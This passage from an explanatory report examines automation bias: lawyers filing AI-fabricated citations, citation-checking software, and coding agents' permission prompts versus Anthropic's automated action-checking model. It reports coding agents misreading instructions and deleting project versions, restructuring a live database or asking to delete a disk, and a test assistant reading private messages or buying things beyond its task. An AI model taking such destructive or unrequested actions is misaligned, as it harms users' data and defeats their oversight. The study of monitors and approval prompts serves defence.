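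These explanations are weak evidence about the real causes, because people facing punishment have reason to choose whichever one sounds best. Ignorance, a common excuse, can't explain every case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. When told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

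### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a system that is usually right, and so to overlook its errors or stop checking for them. It is related to habituation, in which people lose interest in a repeated warning.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent automation bias. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) highlights a study that found evidence of it in doctors using language models. In another recent study, cited in WVU's *The Bill Comes Due* (2026), AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The task was unusually hard, given the 27% accuracy without AI, and AI advice would presumably help with many easier ones. But the rise in confidence is a bad sign for any rule that relies on people noticing when the AI is wrong.

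Better models can make the bias worse. At the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, 1.23%, a careful lawyer would look up about 80 genuine citations for every fake. After several briefs with no fakes, checking would feel like a waste of time. Yet if errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.9877^20). At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance would be 74%. Fakes probably cluster in difficult briefs, which would lower both figures.

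Checking has also become more work. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and draw on less famous cases. A lawyer may recognise a landmark decision from memory but has to look up and read an obscure one.

### Do penalties deter?

Some penalties are now severe. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, penalties totalled $110,204. A New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The same month, a Canadian lawyer was ordered to pay $31,150 in costs, an amount that an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called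 the highest in the country.

The typical penalty is much smaller. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*, and some of these payments cover the opponent's legal fees. Only 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction.

Penalties have not become more common relative to cases either. Langham's figures, which include people representing themselves, show monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 in 2026 (9%). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 59 to 21. Some 2026 cases may still lead to penalties. Judges can also be more lenient with people who have no lawyer, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state courts were not imposing large fines on them. But the share of American cases involving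 people without lawyers hardly changed between the two years, so it can't explain the drop.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the size of the penalty does. Suppose that checking a brief takes a lawyer three hours, worth $900, and that one unchecked brief in a hundred leads to the median penalty of $3,000. The expected penalty is then $30 per unchecked brief. A penalty as large as the one in *Couvrette* would raise it to about $1,100, only about $200 more than the cost of checking. The example leaves out embarrassment and lost clients, which may worry lawyers more than a fine, but these also seem remote to someone who doesn't expect to get caught.

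Deterrence also depends on people weighing the risk. A lawyer who believes the tool is accurate sees no risk, and a tired one may forget to check.

Judges often punish lawyers more for covering up a failure to check a filing than for the failure itself. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and said it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* and found that judges in many of them called an early admission the simplest way to avoid or reduce a sanction. This leniency helps the court by encouraging lawyers to correct the record quickly, but it also reduces the penalty for skipping the check if a lawyer is prepared to confess.

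This evidence doesn't prove that penalties are useless, because there is no comparison group of lawyers who face the same temptations without them. Carelessness might be much more common if courts had never fined anyone.

### Checking citations automatically

Software could make detection far more certain. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flag those it can't find. The service is good at catching invented cases, but someone still has to read the real ones carefully to check whether they support the argument.

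AI systems can attempt both. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when briefs were unlikely to contain AI-written text, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had decided, many of them wrong. They then tested AI agents that could search legal databases and the web. *Recall* is the share of errors that a system finds, and *precision* is the share of its warnings that are correct.

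| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the researchers' software | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

GPT-5 found more errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented cases but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in practice, since about a quarter of the test citations were false and most real briefs contain far fewer errors. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that the original human authors had missed.

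Gaps in the databases cause some of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that the Free Law Project's lookup could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as hallucinated, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged two-thirds. A court that automatically rejected every unmatched citation would punish people who cited real cases, especially obscure ones. Canada has less of this problem because a single free database covers all its courts. One Canadian tribunal said checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

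If software wrongly flags a real case before filing, the lawyer spends a few minutes opening the case and confirming that it is real. The same error in a disciplinary hearing could damage an innocent person's career. Courts could run the software as a document is uploaded and ask the filer for a copy of any decision it can't find, much as Reddit's Post Guidance stops a faulty post before anyone else sees it. Invented cases would then rarely reach a judge, even if the filer hadn't checked them.

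Someone would still have to read the cited cases to catch any that the brief misrepresents. Automation bias applies to checking software too, and a lawyer whose brief has passed an automatic check sees even less reason to open the cases. Yet GPT-5 missed about one in six of the errors in the test.

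## Approval prompts in coding agents

A programmer using a *coding agent*, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer, may face dozens of safety decisions a day while trying to do other work. Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, after a study in which testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

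### What the user has to decide

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a bug, and the agent needs to run a command, such as one that installs a missing component. The agent shows the command in a permission prompt, and the programmer can allow it, refuse it, or turn off prompts for commands of that kind.

To answer an approval prompt properly, the user has to work out what the command would do, whether the task needs it, and whether its effects are reversible. Reviewing the finished code can't replace this check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code it produces.

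Coding agents do sometimes request dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists incidents from the company's records. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of a project from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer whose agent asked for permission to delete the C drive, normally the main disk on a Windows computer.

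### Browser warnings that people obeyed

Web browsers had a similar problem long before coding agents existed. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users who had agreed to share their data responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Felt worked for Google, which makes Chrome, and Akhawe built the Firefox measurements as an intern at Mozilla. The table gives the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the website.

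| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users obeyed five of the six warnings. The warnings about malicious software and fake sites were nearly always right, and users obeyed them between 77% and 93% of the time. These figures are strong evidence against the view, held by many security experts at the time, that people ignored warnings almost regardless of their content. According to Adrienne Porter Felt's publications page at Google Research, later design improvements raised compliance further, although many people still didn't understand the warnings.

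Chrome's SSL warning did much worse. False alarms were common because a badly configured website can trigger an SSL warning without an attack. Chrome also showed the same warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site. Chrome users bypassed the most frequent type of SSL warning 82% of the time, typically within about 1.7 seconds. They bypassed the rarer warning for expired security certificates 57% of the time and took about a second longer. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this difference as a sign of fatigue.

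A coding agent's approval prompts resemble Chrome's SSL warning more than the warnings people obeyed, because they appear often and most concern something harmless. Technical skill may not do much to make users heed them. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, bypassed 35% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 9% of Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against such sites. The pattern did not hold for every warning.

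### How attention falls with repetition

Habituation begins quickly. In a brain-scanning experiment, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes while showing them the same warnings four times a day (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Attention fell within each session and partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

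Less attention does not necessarily mean less compliance, so the same researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked students to install and rate three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on this rule before starting.

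The 102 students who took part for at least half of the days saw 7,248 of these notices, 2,695 of which contained a forbidden permission. At the start, they refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose notices always looked the same refused only 55%, while those randomly assigned to see notices that changed in colour, layout or animation still refused 76%. Varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

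This is an unusually direct measurement of a compliance rate. Everyone had passed the quiz, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the fall. Some students may have relaxed because nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, rather than from inattention. They saw fewer than five notices a day on average. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes, and far fewer than a third of them are dangerous.

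### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a measurement of how often people catch a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside research company, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not what the evaluation measured.

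Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Readers can use the published totals to calculate how often the testers and the check agreed.

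| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. Those six were about 5% of the commands the check missed, so in this experiment human review was poor both as a first defence and as a backup.

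The testers did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for instance by clicking faster from the start.

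Habituation also can't be the main reason for the low overall figure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Vance and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people saw the same ordinary message many times in quick succession. When its content changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

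### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the check, which lets agents work longer without stopping. According to the same announcement, business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's March test, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by the company's own staff. The high score in August probably doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately, although the two tests used different commands.

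A more serious problem is that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Browser research suggests this makes people less careful. Akhawe and Felt found that users bypassed 33% of Firefox's SSL warnings in everyday browsing, while two laboratory studies of a similar warning recorded rates of roughly 55% to 80%. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

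If the test setting inflated approvals by the same proportion in Anthropic's experiment, programmers working on their own projects would approve about 36% to 52% of clearly dangerous commands instead of 86%. This adjustment is very rough because the prompts and people were different, and the wording of Firefox's warning had changed between the studies. Even the adjusted rate would be a poor result for a safety measure. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, which would have lowered the approval rate in the experiment.

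### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the data it published in March. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because most requests are safe. If ten in every thousand requests are dangerous, a careful user who refuses only those ten approves 99% of requests. A careless user who refuses 30 at random approves 97% and, on average, stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones.

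By comparison, when Claude Code described what it intended to do before starting a task, users rejected 39% of these plans. The same people evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. But plans are few, use ordinary language, and concern what users care about most, which is whether the agent has understood the job. Many rejections probably meant that the user wanted something different, rather than that the plan seemed unsafe. The survey by Wu and colleagues supports that reading. When programmers were asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% said that it was about to run a risky command.

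Many people avoid the prompts altogether, which is the clearest sign that they find them a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Anthropic lets users switch prompts off, so this isn't a breach, although one command for it has "dangerously" in its name. It can also be sensible when the agent runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything important. But sessions with prompts off have no answers to count, so the 97% leaves out the users who found prompts most annoying.

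### What independent researchers found

Surveys by researchers outside Anthropic also suggest that inattention is common, though less extreme than the company's experiment implies. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

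Three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If that is true, the average level of attention overstates the danger, because people save their effort for the requests that matter. Anthropic's testers did not reliably look more closely at such requests, but they had no files of their own to protect.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Of the programmers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often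 people had used agents.

These surveys rely on self-reports, so respondents may understate their carelessness. Neither sample represents programmers in general. A hurried approval can be reasonable if the user has already limited what the agent can access.

The only independent experiment here that counted people's decisions had a much better result than Anthropic's. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an imaginary assistant through a scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

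Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them, which gave them good reason to stay alert. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, and "Buy a lounge pass for $25" is easier to judge than a line of code. The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some participants may have welcomed them. For example, nearly nine in ten approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The result suggests that people can supervise an agent moderately well when requests are few and easy to understand, as expected from the browser research.

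Asking people to decide in advance did not help. Another 35 participants set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions, yet they felt as much in control as the other participants.

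### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. Anthropic has now made automated review the default for most of its users, though they can switch back to prompts.

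Its check is a separate AI model that compares an action with what the user asked for. It lets routine actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the limits of the project. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. A measure that depended mostly on the user therefore becomes one the provider runs, which is a step up the hierarchy of controls. The check became the default on individual and team subscriptions in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

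The check makes mistakes too. When Anthropic tested it in March on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% from sampling error alone. Some of the 52 were in the sample because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch such actions. The sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed, at the time or later.

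In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An instruction to tidy up a project, for example, doesn't necessarily authorise deleting part of its history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checks in three coding agents on routine development tasks and found that they work better with an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. The check therefore still depends on users to some extent, because a vague instruction makes it harder to determine what they have authorised.

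Anthropic's evidence from real use favours the check. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with the check. A model graded the harm. But users chose which mode to work in, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Because the sample includes only flagged sessions, neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

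Automation could also increase the number of dangerous actions, because agents that don't have to stop for approval can do more. In the tester experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the check let through as many as the testers did. If users were more attentive than the testers, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

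Whether the check is an improvement therefore depends on what it replaces. Someone who had switched prompts off gains protection and loses nothing. Anthropic conceded in March that the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command. The company called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and in August still advised users to review changes to critical live systems themselves.

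That advice is sensible, but it relies on people being careful when the stakes are high, and the survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they are. The survey included 65 programmers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these programmers reported approving actions without close review more often than other programmers did.

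It might help if the check referred only suspicious requests to users, since people obeyed browser warnings that were usually right. Yan tested a version of this with a third group of 44 people. A model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who had to approve everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer interruptions might help only over a longer period. Automation bias could reduce that benefit, as it could with automatic citation checks.
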